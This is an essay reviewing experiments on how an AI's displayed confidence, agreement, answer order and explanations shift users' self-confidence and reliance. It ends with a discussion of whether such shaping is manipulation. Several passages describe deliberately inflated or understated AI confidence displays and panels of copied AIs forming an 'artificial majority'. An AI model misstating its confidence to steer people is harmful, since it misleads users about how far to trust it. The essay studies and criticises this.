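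The figure of 201 counts people whose calibration would get worse if their confidence moved closer to the AI's, whether or not it did get worse. Within that group, people whose confidence was closer to the AI's had a higher expected calibration error (ECE). The correlation between ECE and the gap in confidence was −0.80 with accuracy held constant. But this follows almost entirely from arithmetic, because if two people are equally accurate and both overconfident, the one whose confidence is nearer to the AI's 80.4% must be more overconfident.

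Comparing participants with one another gives more independent evidence. In the first stage, more accurate participants tended to be more confident, though the correlation was weak (0.17, statistically significant). In the two later stages, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.03, and neither was significant. Confidence had apparently become a poorer guide to who was good at the task, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

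Drift in people's stated confidence is a problem for any system that uses it. When the software took whichever answer came with higher confidence, participants whose confidence was less well calibrated (a higher ECE) ended up with less accurate joint decisions (a correlation of −0.43). Drift also makes it harder to correct a loan officer's stated confidence using her past record. If her confidence drifts once she starts working with the AI, the correction will be wrong, and the designer will have to keep re-estimating it.

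### Agreement, order and explanations

Hiding the AI's confidence would not remove the AI's influence, because people also react to whether it agrees with them. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A synthetic voice then recommended a diagnosis that, by design, matched the participant's choice half the time and contradicted it the other half, regardless of medical merit.

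Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the voice contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence, while contradiction barely changed it. The study's design determined when the voice agreed, not the difficulty of the case, so this is good evidence that agreement itself makes people more confident. Uninformative advice that agreed with users half the time would therefore raise their confidence on average.

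Panels of AI advisers had a more balanced effect. In *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 people predicted incomes, reoffending or speed-date outcomes, with advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time. They rated their confidence from 0 to 6 before and after seeing the advice.

| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AIs, all agreeing | 3.90 → 4.41 | 3.66 → 4.06 | 3.86 → 4.26 |
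| Three AIs, split two to one | 3.47 → 3.26 | 3.69 → 3.46 | 3.58 → 3.36 |
| Five AIs, all agreeing | 4.16 → 4.59 | 3.57 → 3.91 | 3.81 → 4.30 |
| Five AIs, split four to one | 3.65 → 3.87 | 3.61 → 3.62 | 3.50 → 3.65 |
| Five AIs, split three to two | 3.79 → 3.17 | 3.54 → 3.13 | 3.35 → 3.21 |

Users' confidence rose significantly whenever the panel of AIs was unanimous. It fell when one of three AIs disagreed with the others, and it did not rise significantly when one of five did. An even closer split lowered it on two of the three tasks. A designer with several models can show all their answers, only the majority's or just one, and that choice affects how sure users feel. The researchers warn that, because AIs are easy to copy, someone could use many of them to create an "artificial majority".

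Users' confidence may also depend on whether they see the AI's answer before giving their own. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education* (2026), Wang, Ni and colleagues had 59 trainee teachers predict the final grades of 25 students. Some saw the AI's prediction before making their own, and the rest answered first and could then revise. Those who answered first were less confident in their final predictions. The difference was largest when the teachers disagreed with the AI. In those cases, confidence was 5.26 on a seven-point scale for those who answered first and 5.94 for those who saw the AI's prediction first. The order had no significant direct effect on the size of their errors.

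People who have already committed to an answer probably notice a disagreement with the AI more than people who see the AI's answer first. If this result holds up in larger samples, the judge-advisor procedure, in which participants answer before seeing advice, also affects confidence. Participants in experiments that use it may be less sure of their decisions than staff at work who see the AI's recommendation from the start.

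Explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. In the small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, average confidence was 3.66 out of 5 before any advice, 3.61 after the AI's prediction and 3.81 after an explanation of it. The explanation did not improve accuracy any further. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people who classified news with the help of a language model. Their average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75, while their agreement with the reference labels stayed at about 50%.

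Other design choices seem to make little difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were equally confident with either of two kinds of explanation or none, though they were more confident when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 out of 7) than when it was low (about 5.6). Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found no difference between a human-like and a machine-like voice. These experiments could have missed small effects, but they suggest that some designs affect self-confidence much less than others.

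An AI could change people's self-confidence even if they never see how confident it is. In the fact-checking experiments, the approach that worked best was to let the AI decide the cases it was sure about, which leaves people with a different mix of cases. Van Marcke et al. found that training on hard cases left people less confident than training on easy ones. If the cases an AI passes on are also hard for people, staff who see little else could come to underrate themselves in the same way.

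### Confidence in oneself and confidence in the final answer

Many of these experiments measured confidence in a final answer, after people had seen the advice. That is not the same as self-confidence, and it can change for good reasons. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they agree, the chance that they are right is

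0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 90%.

If they disagree, the AI's answer is the better choice, but the chance that it is right is only

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%.

A sensible person would therefore become more confident after agreement and less confident after disagreement, while still believing she is right 70% of the time on her own. The panel results roughly fit this pattern, but the people who heard a voice contradict their diagnosis hardly lost any confidence.

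*As Confidence Aligns* found that among participants who used the AI as an adviser, confidence in their first answers differed from the AI's confidence by 7.9 points on average. For their final answers, the difference was only 3.0 points. The closer match in final answers is mostly reasonable, because someone who adopts an answer from an AI that is 80% sure has grounds for being about 80% sure of it. The drift toward the AI's confidence in first answers is harder to justify. The AI's figures might suggest that the task is easier than it seemed, but they aren't evidence that the participant is good at it.

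A designer can therefore change what a user believes about the AI, about herself, or both. If she is told that the AI is right 80% of the time, she or her employer can check that claim against the AI's record. A change in her self-confidence affects decisions she makes without the AI, and *As Confidence Aligns* suggests that such a change can happen without anyone making a claim about her.

### Pairing overconfident people with a less confident AI

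*As Confidence Aligns* suggests that designers could use this drift. If people's confidence moves towards the AI's, an overconfident user could become better calibrated by working with a less confident AI. NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), an article from the lead researchers' own National University of Singapore, describes how an AI could adjust its displayed confidence to encourage people who doubt themselves and restrain those who are too sure. It also warns that the same effect can mislead people. The experiment did not test the idea, because no participant was given a more or less confident AI.

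One difficulty is that the displayed figure also tells people how far to rely on the AI. Let c be a person's confidence, k the AI's displayed confidence, and d the share of the distance that she drifts, somewhere between 0 and 1. Her new confidence is c + d(k − c), so the distance that remains between the two figures is

k − [c + d(k − c)] = (1 − d)(k − c).

Drift brings the user's confidence and the AI's stated confidence closer together without ever changing which is higher. If she follows whichever of them is more confident, drift alone will never change her decision, but a change in the AI's displayed confidence can.

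Suppose a user is 75% sure of her answers but right only 64% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and her confidence moves 40% of the way toward the AI's stated confidence.

| Displayed AI confidence | Her confidence after the drift | Her calibration | What she does when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (accurate) | 77% | Slightly worse | Takes the AI's answer |
| 65% (understated) | 71% | Better | Keeps her own answer |

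The understated figure makes her better calibrated but leads her to reject advice she should have taken. Real users don't follow the higher figure this strictly, but an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that this can still happen. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI displayed an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

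| Average displayed confidence | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (understated) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overstated) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

People gained most from the AI whose stated confidence was accurate. Only 29% of those who saw understated confidence and 26% of those who saw overstated confidence recognised it as such.

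An AI that is less confident because it is less accurate would avoid the false confidence figures, but its advice would be worse. The idea makes more sense as training, in which a person practises with a cautious AI and then works without one. In the experiment with pictures of white blood cells, the group that practised with the cautious AI became better calibrated. They took the final test without AI advice, so they had none to reject.

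### Overstating the AI's confidence

Researchers had already tried the opposite distortion. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), started from the observation that people often fail to use good advice. Their participants dated paintings, recognised cities, spotted sarcasm and guessed incomes. Alone, they were right between 64% and 73% of the time, depending on the task. The advice was right about 80% of the time, and participants knew this, but they changed their response after only about half of the recommendations. (The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.)

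The researchers used these data to build a model of how people respond to advice. It predicts first whether a person will adjust their answer at all, and then by how much. They then looked for the way of displaying the AI's confidence that would lead the simulated people to the best final answers. If A is the log-odds of the AI's original confidence in the answer it recommends, the displayed confidence is

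1 / (1 + exp(−(αA + β))).

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display is accurate. Raising β raises the lowest confidence the AI ever shows. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. The adjustment never changes the recommended answer or how recommendations rank by confidence. The best setting for the simulated people had a large β, so the AI never appeared unsure.

In a test with about 50 new US participants per task, overstating the AI's confidence led to more accurate final answers than showing the original figures on nearly all the tasks. The gains were larger for paintings (where the advice was right 90% of the time) and cities (87%) than for sarcasm and incomes (both 78%). British participants did only the paintings and cities tasks, where overstating confidence raised accuracy by 8.5 and 1.7 percentage points respectively.

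Vodrahalli and colleagues conceded that their AI could mislead users and said the method was not suitable for practical use. They meant to show that designers should consider how people respond to an AI. They described the adjustment as a possible nudge to help people absorb what a probability means. They had not studied experts or how people adapt over time.

The gains are plausible when the AI is much better than its users. Overstated confidence makes people accept more advice, both right and wrong, so it helps if the AI is usually right when it and the user disagree. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the AI was right only 70% of the time, overstatement reduced the benefit of the advice.

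Vodrahalli and colleagues inflated the AI's displayed confidence to change how people used the AI, not how confident they were in themselves. But if confidence alignment is real, seeing the inflated figure would also move users' confidence in their own answers towards it. An employee who works for months with an AI that never appears unsure could become more confident in her unaided judgment without becoming more skilled. Researchers who measured only final answers would not detect this.

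### When confidence points the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues present the results of *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026) as a warning against distorting confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. A simulated AI offered advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% alone.

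The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated when it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated when it was low for a right answer or high for a wrong one. The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where its confidence was calibrated, but by only 2 points on the seven where it was miscalibrated. On those seven, participants were more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and much more likely to reject the AI's right answer and keep their own wrong one.

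Fregosi and colleagues' result shows that people respond strongly to a confidence label, but it is weak evidence against what Vodrahalli and colleagues did. Fregosi and colleagues apply "calibrated" to single answers, much as the confidence-correctness framework applies "matched", so even an AI that is well calibrated overall would count as miscalibrated whenever one of its high-confidence answers was wrong. In effect, they compared puzzles where the label pointed towards the truth with puzzles where it pointed away. Vodrahalli and colleagues instead made every recommendation look more confident, and never gave a weaker one a higher figure than a stronger one.

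Overstating the AI's confidence in all its advice might have helped with the logic puzzles, because people who solve only about a quarter of them alone have few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to correct. Fregosi and colleagues also showed everyone the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles. Their warning is strongest where users are often right and the AI makes confident mistakes, because inflated confidence figures then make it harder for users to tell when they should trust their own answers.

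### Whether people learn to correct for distorted confidence

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that exaggeration would stop working once people learned to discount it. *Learning to Trust* tests whether people do learn. Its 200 participants watched an animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most, and judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could only succeed by learning what the AI's confidence meant. After each of the 50 rounds, they were told whether they had judged correctly.

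| The AI's confidence was... | Correct judgments in the first ten rounds | Correct judgments in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People who saw inflated or understated confidence eventually judged the AI as well as those who saw standard figures. Those who saw reversed confidence had much more difficulty, and 44% of them still scored 60% or lower in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

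The researchers describe the learning with a simple equation:

logit(v) = b + w × logit(c)

Here c is the confidence that the AI displays, and v is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right. b reflects how far the person trusts the AI in general, and w how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. After each round, b and w change in proportion to how wrong the estimate was. When the AI shows 50%, logit(c) is zero, so v depends only on b. At the start, participants took a displayed 50% to mean about a 65% chance of being right. By the end, b had fallen to about −1.9 for those with the overconfident AI, so they took the same 50% to mean about 13%. For those with the underconfident AI, b had risen to about 2.5, so they took it to mean about 92%.

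So people can learn to see through a consistent exaggeration fairly quickly, but this experiment made it easy. Participants had immediate feedback and no opinion of their own to defend, and their only task was to assess the AI. In Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs, participants practised without feedback, and most failed to notice that the AI's confidence was 10 points off. In a second experiment, with 126 other people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. But they also came to distrust the AI's predictions and rejected more good advice, so their results did not significantly improve.

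An exaggerated display is therefore likely to last longest where users rarely learn whether the AI was right, as with many medical diagnoses and investments. In those cases, users are least able to protect themselves from it, and the designer is least able to check that it still helps.

*Learning to Trust* also does not address whether people correct their self-confidence. Someone could learn that an AI's 90% means 70% and still keep the self-confidence that had drifted upwards before they found out. They would need feedback on their own answers, rather than the AI's, to see this. Such feedback weakened the drift in *As Confidence Aligns*.

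### What follows if no design is neutral

A designer has to decide whether to display the AI's confidence, when to show its answer and whether to explain that answer. Any of these choices may change people's self-confidence, even if the designer never considers it. Removing the AI wouldn't provide a neutral baseline either, since most people in Cau and Spano's first study were overconfident without any AI. A designer can avoid trying to change people's confidence but can't guarantee that it will stay the same.

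Design affects users' confidence whatever designers do, but this doesn't by itself justify choosing the level that leads to the best decisions, although supporters of shaping could argue that it does. Similarly, a doctor's tone of voice will always affect how frightened her patients are. She ought to know this, but it doesn't entitle her to frighten them into accepting the treatment she prefers.

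The argument also applies only to influence that a designer can't avoid. A designer can avoid displaying 80% confidence for an AI that is right 70% of the time. And if feedback on people's own answers would prevent a lasting drift in their self-confidence, a company that could provide that feedback but chooses not to can't call the drift inevitable.

However, because designers cannot avoid influencing users, they have a duty to find out what effect their systems have. A company that measures only the accuracy of final decisions could miss that its staff have become overconfident. To detect this, it would need to record how confident staff are in their own answers, and how often those answers are right, before they start using the AI, while they use it, and during some later work without it.

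Once the company knows the effects, keeping the current design is also a choice. If two honest displays lead to equally good decisions, the company can easily defend picking the one that leaves staff better calibrated. It needs a separate justification if it picks a display to make staff doubt their own answers when they have good reason to trust them, so that they defer to the AI more often.

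## Whether changing confidence makes joint decisions more accurate

An employer could most easily justify making staff doubt their own answers by showing that the staff then make better decisions. No published experiment seems to have tested this, but simple arithmetic is enough to estimate how much such an intervention could improve decisions and when it would make them worse.

### What an extra switch is worth

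In a task with two options, a person and an AI who disagree can't both be wrong. Switching to the AI's answer gains a correct decision if the AI was right and loses one if the person was. Let A be the share of all cases in which only the AI is right, and H the share in which only the person is right. An intervention that changes how often people switch will change joint accuracy by

A × (change in acceptance rate when the AI is right) − H × (change in acceptance rate when the AI is wrong).

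Suppose the intervention raises both acceptance rates by the same amount. Joint accuracy then changes by that amount times A − H. The AI's accuracy is A plus the share of cases in which both are right, and the person's accuracy is H plus the same share, so A − H is the difference between their accuracies:

change in joint accuracy = rise in acceptance rate × (AI accuracy − human accuracy).

In the stock-forecasting experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, the acceptance rate was 0.19 higher among unsure participants than among confident ones. If a designer could raise the acceptance rate by that much among people who are right 65% of the time, joint accuracy would rise by 1.9 percentage points (0.19 × 0.10) with an AI that is right 75% of the time, and fall by 1.9 points with one that is right 55% of the time.

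This holds whether or not the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. But it assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with them, and that the intervention doesn't change how accurate their first answers are.

Interventions that involve practice will often violate the second assumption. If someone switches to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, joint accuracy is 0.7 times their own accuracy plus 0.3 times the AI's. Practice that raises their own accuracy from 65% to 70% therefore adds 3.5 points, nearly twice as much as the large rise in acceptance did. The extra practice that Ma and his co-authors gave their feedback group thus matters a great deal.

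### What the measured acceptance rates imply

People don't switch equally often to right and wrong advice, so a better estimate uses the separate acceptance rates that Takayanagi and colleagues measured. The table below applies these rates to people who are right 65% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. The AI alone is right in 0.75 × 0.35 = 26.25% of cases, and the person alone in 0.65 × 0.25 = 16.25%. At the start, people are confident in half of each kind of case and unsure in the other half.

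| People's confidence | Acceptance when the AI is right | Acceptance when the AI is wrong | Joint accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High in half the cases, low in half | 34.6% | 32.1% | 68.9% | – |
| Low in every case | 41.2% | 43.2% | 68.8% | −0.07 |
| High in every case | 27.9% | 20.9% | 68.9% | +0.07 |
| Low when the AI is right, high when it is wrong | 41.2% | 20.9% | 72.4% | +3.6 |

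These figures are an illustration, not a result of the experiment. They assume that people whose confidence changes will behave like people who already had that level of confidence, which nobody has tested, and that confident and unsure people are equally accurate.

Even so, the second row is surprising because the AI is ten points more accurate than the people, yet making everyone unsure does not improve joint accuracy. Accepting more good advice adds about 1.75 points, but accepting more bad advice subtracts about 1.81. A designer who assumed that extra switches would be as likely on good advice as on bad would have expected a gain.

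Perfectly targeted changes in confidence would add about 3.6 points to joint accuracy, far less than a reader might expect from "nearly 50%", and the pair would still be 2.6 points less accurate than the AI alone. A designer who knew enough to target perfectly could reach 91% accuracy by choosing the answers directly. If the designer's guesses were right in only 70% of disagreements, using them to choose the answers would raise joint accuracy to 78.5%, compared with 70.3% from using them to change people's confidence.

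The gain from targeting would also be smaller if the person and the AI found the same cases hard. They would disagree less often, so A and H would both shrink, although the difference between them would stay at ten points. In the extreme case, where the AI is right whenever the person is, H is zero, A is 10%, and perfect targeting adds only about 0.7 points.

### Why average confidence is not enough

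If people are equally likely to switch to the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong, the pair's accuracy is a weighted average of the person's and the AI's. Switching more often moves the pair's accuracy towards the AI's, and switching less often moves it towards the person's. Neither change can make the pair more accurate than both of its members. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, make the same point about rules that ignore confidence. For example, if a coin toss settles every disagreement, the pair's accuracy is halfway between its members'.

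A person and an AI working together seldom do better than either would alone. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone (a standardised difference of −0.23).

Guo and colleagues also give formulas for how much a pair can gain, but these are less reliable. Their formula for the maximum gain with independent errors gives half the better member's error rate even when neither member's confidence is informative. That contradicts their own result that a pair can't gain without informative confidence.

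For a person and an AI to be more accurate together than either is alone, the person has to switch to the AI's answer mainly when the AI is right. Metacognitive sensitivity matters for this, and researchers often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is 0.5 for someone whose confidence is unrelated to whether they are right and 1 for someone who is always more confident when right.

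Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), derive a formula that connects sensitivity to joint accuracy. Suppose an AI always has the same chance c of being right, while a person is right with probability θ and is surer of some answers than others. For each case, the pair uses whichever answer is more likely to be right. Joint accuracy is then

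c × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)], where r = (logit(c) − logit(θ)) / d − d/2.

Here d is the distance between the person's average confidence when right and when wrong, measured in standard deviations on the logit scale, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The square brackets after c contain the share of cases that go to the AI, including both those the person got right and those she got wrong. The last term is the share of cases in which she keeps a right answer. The AUC equals Φ(d/√2).

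For a person who is right 65% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| The person's AUC | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.0% |
| 0.6 | 75.3% |
| 0.7 | 77.3% |
| 0.8 | 80.2% |
| 0.9 | 83.8% |

The person in the bottom row is better at judging which of her answers to keep than the person in the top row, but no better at the task itself. At an AUC of 0.6, she gains almost nothing because very few of her answers are more than 75% likely to be right.

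The formula also shows when changing average confidence is worthwhile. Someone with an AUC of 0.8 who is too overconfident ever to switch will be right 65% of the time. Lowering her confidence to an accurate level would make her give up her weakest answers first, and the pair could reach 80.2%. Lowering it until she always switches would bring the pair back down to 75%. For someone with an AUC of 0.5, no change in average confidence can raise the pair's accuracy above 75%. So calibration can help people a lot if they already sense which of their answers are weak, but shaping their confidence too far can undo some of that benefit.

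### Metacognitive sensitivity in human-AI teams

The formula assumes that people are perfectly calibrated and always make the best choice, so the table shows upper limits. Li and Steyvers tested the formula's predictions on existing data from people who had classified noisy images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They combined these answers with those of 20 versions of image-recognition models, making 4,000 human-AI pairs. A computer converted each side's confidence into how often that side was right at that level, then picked the answer more likely to be right.

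Pairs did better when the person had higher metacognitive sensitivity, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of both members. Some less accurate people ended up in more accurate pairs because their confidence was more informative. The AI's sensitivity helped too, but its measured effect was about half as large as the formula predicted (regression coefficients of 0.07 and 0.15). The gains in the table above may therefore be too high. No participant saw the AI's answers, so the simulation can't show whether people would use their own confidence this well.

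Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, followed this with an experiment on live decisions. They varied the AI's sensitivity, not the people's, and randomly assigned each of 110 participants to one of five AIs. Each participant watched 100 short animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common in each. After each answer, they rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise.

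| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People advised by an AI whose confidence carried no information were about as accurate as the AI alone. When an equally accurate AI was nearly always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, people using it were 12 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. An AI that was right 55% of the time was slightly less accurate than the people it advised, but together they were right 78% of the time. That was significantly more often than people who used an AI that was right 66% of the time and had an AUC of 0.89 or lower.

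This is good evidence that people can use informative confidence when they see it. Each group had only 21 to 23 members, but accuracy rose steadily with the AI's sensitivity. The conditions were favourable, though. Participants learned the right answer after every animation, so they could work out what the AI's confidence meant, and few real systems are likely to have an AUC of 0.99.

The experiment gives designers a reason to make the AI's confidence more informative before they try to change the user's. People can then see when to switch to the AI's answer without doubting themselves in general. But the AI's confidence can't reflect what only the user knows, such as which loan applicants they have met, so the user's own confidence has to be informative in those cases.

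### Whether training can raise people's sensitivity

The most encouraging evidence comes from Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*. In their experiment, 61 people repeatedly judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Over eight sessions they made 2,160 judgments, while the software adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone right about 75% of the time. A control group of 32 earned points for coping with harder images. The other 29 earned points for matching their confidence to their accuracy, using

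points = 1 − (result − p)²,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the confidence rating converted to a probability.

The trained group improved in metacognitive efficiency, a measure of sensitivity that adjusts for how good people are at the task. The control group did not, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.011). Both groups had the same amount of practice, so practice alone can't explain the difference. The trained group's confidence also matched its accuracy better on a memory test it hadn't trained for, but it was unclear whether the gain in efficiency carried over to that test.

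However, the points system was flawed because it treated the lowest rating as a 0% chance of being right and the highest as 100%. A guess between two images is right half the time, so people who were more than 50% sure would earn the most by using only the top two ratings. The trained group's confidence did rise in the first session, but simulations by Carpenter and colleagues suggested that higher ratings alone could not have produced the gain in efficiency.

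Other researchers were not convinced. In their preregistration, *Role of feedback on metacognitive training*, de Gardelle, Faivre and colleagues blamed the earlier result on inconsistent instructions and problems with the rewards. They then repeated the experiment with both problems corrected. In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2021) report moderate evidence that the training had no effect and call earlier claims premature.

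Ordinary feedback doesn't seem to help either. Haddara and Rahnev (2022) ran two large experiments with 518 people, about half of whom learned after each visual judgment whether they were right. Even after seven days of training, this feedback had no effect on metacognitive sensitivity (how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones). In *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning* (2016), people became more accurate and more confident with practice, but their metacognitive sensitivity didn't improve significantly. However, *Cognitive training increases sensitivity to internal uncertainty during decision-making* reports a benefit after three sessions of judging moving dots, with 34 people in each group.

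These experiments make it doubtful that general training can improve people's sense of whether they are right. But they all used simple visual tasks, where people have little else to go on. Professionals can also learn which kinds of case they tend to get wrong. Suppose a loan officer is right about 85% of salaried applicants and 45% of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each, and the AI is right 75% of the time on both. If she knows only that her average is 65%, she should always take the AI's answer, and 75% of decisions will be right. If she knows both figures, she can keep her own answers on salaried applicants and take the AI's on the rest, and 80% will be right. She would be no better at sensing whether a particular answer was right, but she would be more confident on the kind of case where she is more accurate. Her employer could give her these figures from past cases if there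 were enough of each kind.

Explanations from the AI might also help. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews work by von Zahn and colleagues, who found that explanations can improve people's self-monitoring and their decisions about what to delegate. Koch thinks this happens when people can see how their own reasoning differs from the model's. However, in a 301-participant experiment by Steyvers and colleagues that Koch also describes, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

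### Feedback that changed reliance but not self-knowledge

*Designing Against Deskilling*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment on giving people feedback about how they used an AI. The 704 participants practised ten fraction problems, then took a six-question test without help. During practice, most could ask an AI assistant for hints, intermediate results or complete answers. After each problem, some of these participants also read a short note about how they had used the assistant, how much of the work they had done themselves, and what to notice next time.

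The notes cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00). They seem to have worked mainly by interrupting a habit. After asking for one complete answer, people asked for the next one too 70% of the time without the notes and 56% of the time with them. The notes also improved scores on the final test (odds ratio 1.51, 95% interval 0.98 to 2.33). Both results were significant only on the researchers' planned one-sided tests, so the effects could be small.

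Participants' judgments of themselves did not change detectably. People in every group underestimated their test scores, by between 0.5 and 0.9 questions on average. The average AUC was 0.75 for people who got the notes and 0.70 for those who used the assistant without them, but also 0.75 for people who had no AI. The differences between the groups were not significant.

This is weak evidence that the notes had no effect on sensitivity. Each AUC came from only six answers, and the researchers had to leave out 303 participants who got every question right or every question wrong. The notes also weren't designed to improve confidence ratings. The researchers told the language model writing them never to mention whether an answer was correct, so participants couldn't learn from the notes how much to trust their own answers.

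The experiment also doesn't show that relying less on AI improves joint accuracy, because the final test measured what people could do alone. During practice, people with the assistant solved 77% of problems without the notes and 79% with them, compared with 68% for people without AI. Asking a reliable assistant for the answer is a sensible way to get a problem right, even if it is a bad way to learn fractions. The same feedback could improve decisions today without making staff more skilled later, or the reverse, so an employer has to decide which it wants.

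### An experiment that would settle the matter

A convincing test would randomly choose whose confidence to change while giving everyone the same practice. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* (2020) describes a useful model from research on memory aids. Before each practice trial, participants predicted how well they would do. The researchers randomly chose who got feedback on those predictions and kept everything else the same.

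Researchers could do the same with loan officers, using past loans whose outcomes the lender already knows. These would have to be approved loans, since the lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. All the officers would judge the same practice cases and see the correct outcomes. One group would get nothing more, a second would get an honest report on its calibration, and a third would see its accuracy for each type of applicant. To change confidence without lying, the researchers could show a fourth group its scores next to those of the lender's best officers, and a fifth group its scores next to those of the weakest.

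Everyone would then judge new cases with an AI's help, half of each group using an AI that is more accurate than the officers and half using one that is less accurate. If changing confidence affects decisions only by changing how often people switch to the AI's answer, lower confidence should raise joint accuracy with the better AI and reduce it with the worse one. The third group would have the best chance of being more accurate than either the officers or the AI alone, because only that group would have been given a way to tell its strong answers from its weak ones.

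The main outcome should be joint accuracy, not the acceptance rate or calibration. The researchers should also record the officers' first answers, to separate gains in skill from gains in reliance. They should record how often the officers change those answers when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

Such an experiment would have to be large. In the dots experiment by Li and Steyvers, the standard deviation of final accuracy over 100 decisions was typically 6 to 10 points within a group. If it were 8 points, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.9 points would require about 280 people per group, and the same chance of detecting 3.6 points would require about 80. Ma and his co-authors had about 60 per group, with 20 decisions each. Few lenders could spare enough officers, so researchers would probably need several lenders. They could also gain precision by measuring each officer's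 accuracy beforehand.

Skilled staff and real stakes matter in the test because work by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that amateurs overrate themselves while professionals distrust the AI. Bonuses for accuracy would raise the stakes, but loan officers may still behave differently when a mistake can damage their reputation or deprive an applicant of a loan. If the first results were good, the lender could repeat the test on live applications, with a second officer reviewing the decisions.

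The researchers should test everyone again some months later, with the AI, without it, and with an AI whose accuracy has changed. Officers who learned to doubt themselves while working with an accurate AI might keep deferring to a less accurate one. The lender should also compare every group with the AI working alone, because an intervention could improve the officers' decisions but still leave those decisions less accurate than those of the AI they are supposed to oversee.

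## Whether changing someone's self-confidence is manipulation

Suppose a lender ran that experiment and found that its officers made better decisions after it made them doubt themselves. Some officers might still complain that the lender had manipulated them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with examples of tactics, including making someone distrust her own judgment so that she follows another person's advice, which many people would call gaslighting. Lowering an officer's confidence so that she follows an AI's advice looks very similar.

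But a driving instructor who reminds an overconfident learner that he has failed three mock tests also makes him doubt himself, and few people would call that manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily become aware. People who don't notice an attempt to influence them can't weigh or resist it, and will think the decision was entirely their own. Susser and colleagues therefore consider the harm to autonomy deeper than any financial loss.

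In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that to manipulate someone is to try to move their beliefs, desires or emotions further from the ideals for such states. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. On this account, the direction of the intended change matters more than secrecy. The relevant ideals are the ones the influencer accepts, just as whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the speaker believes it to be false.

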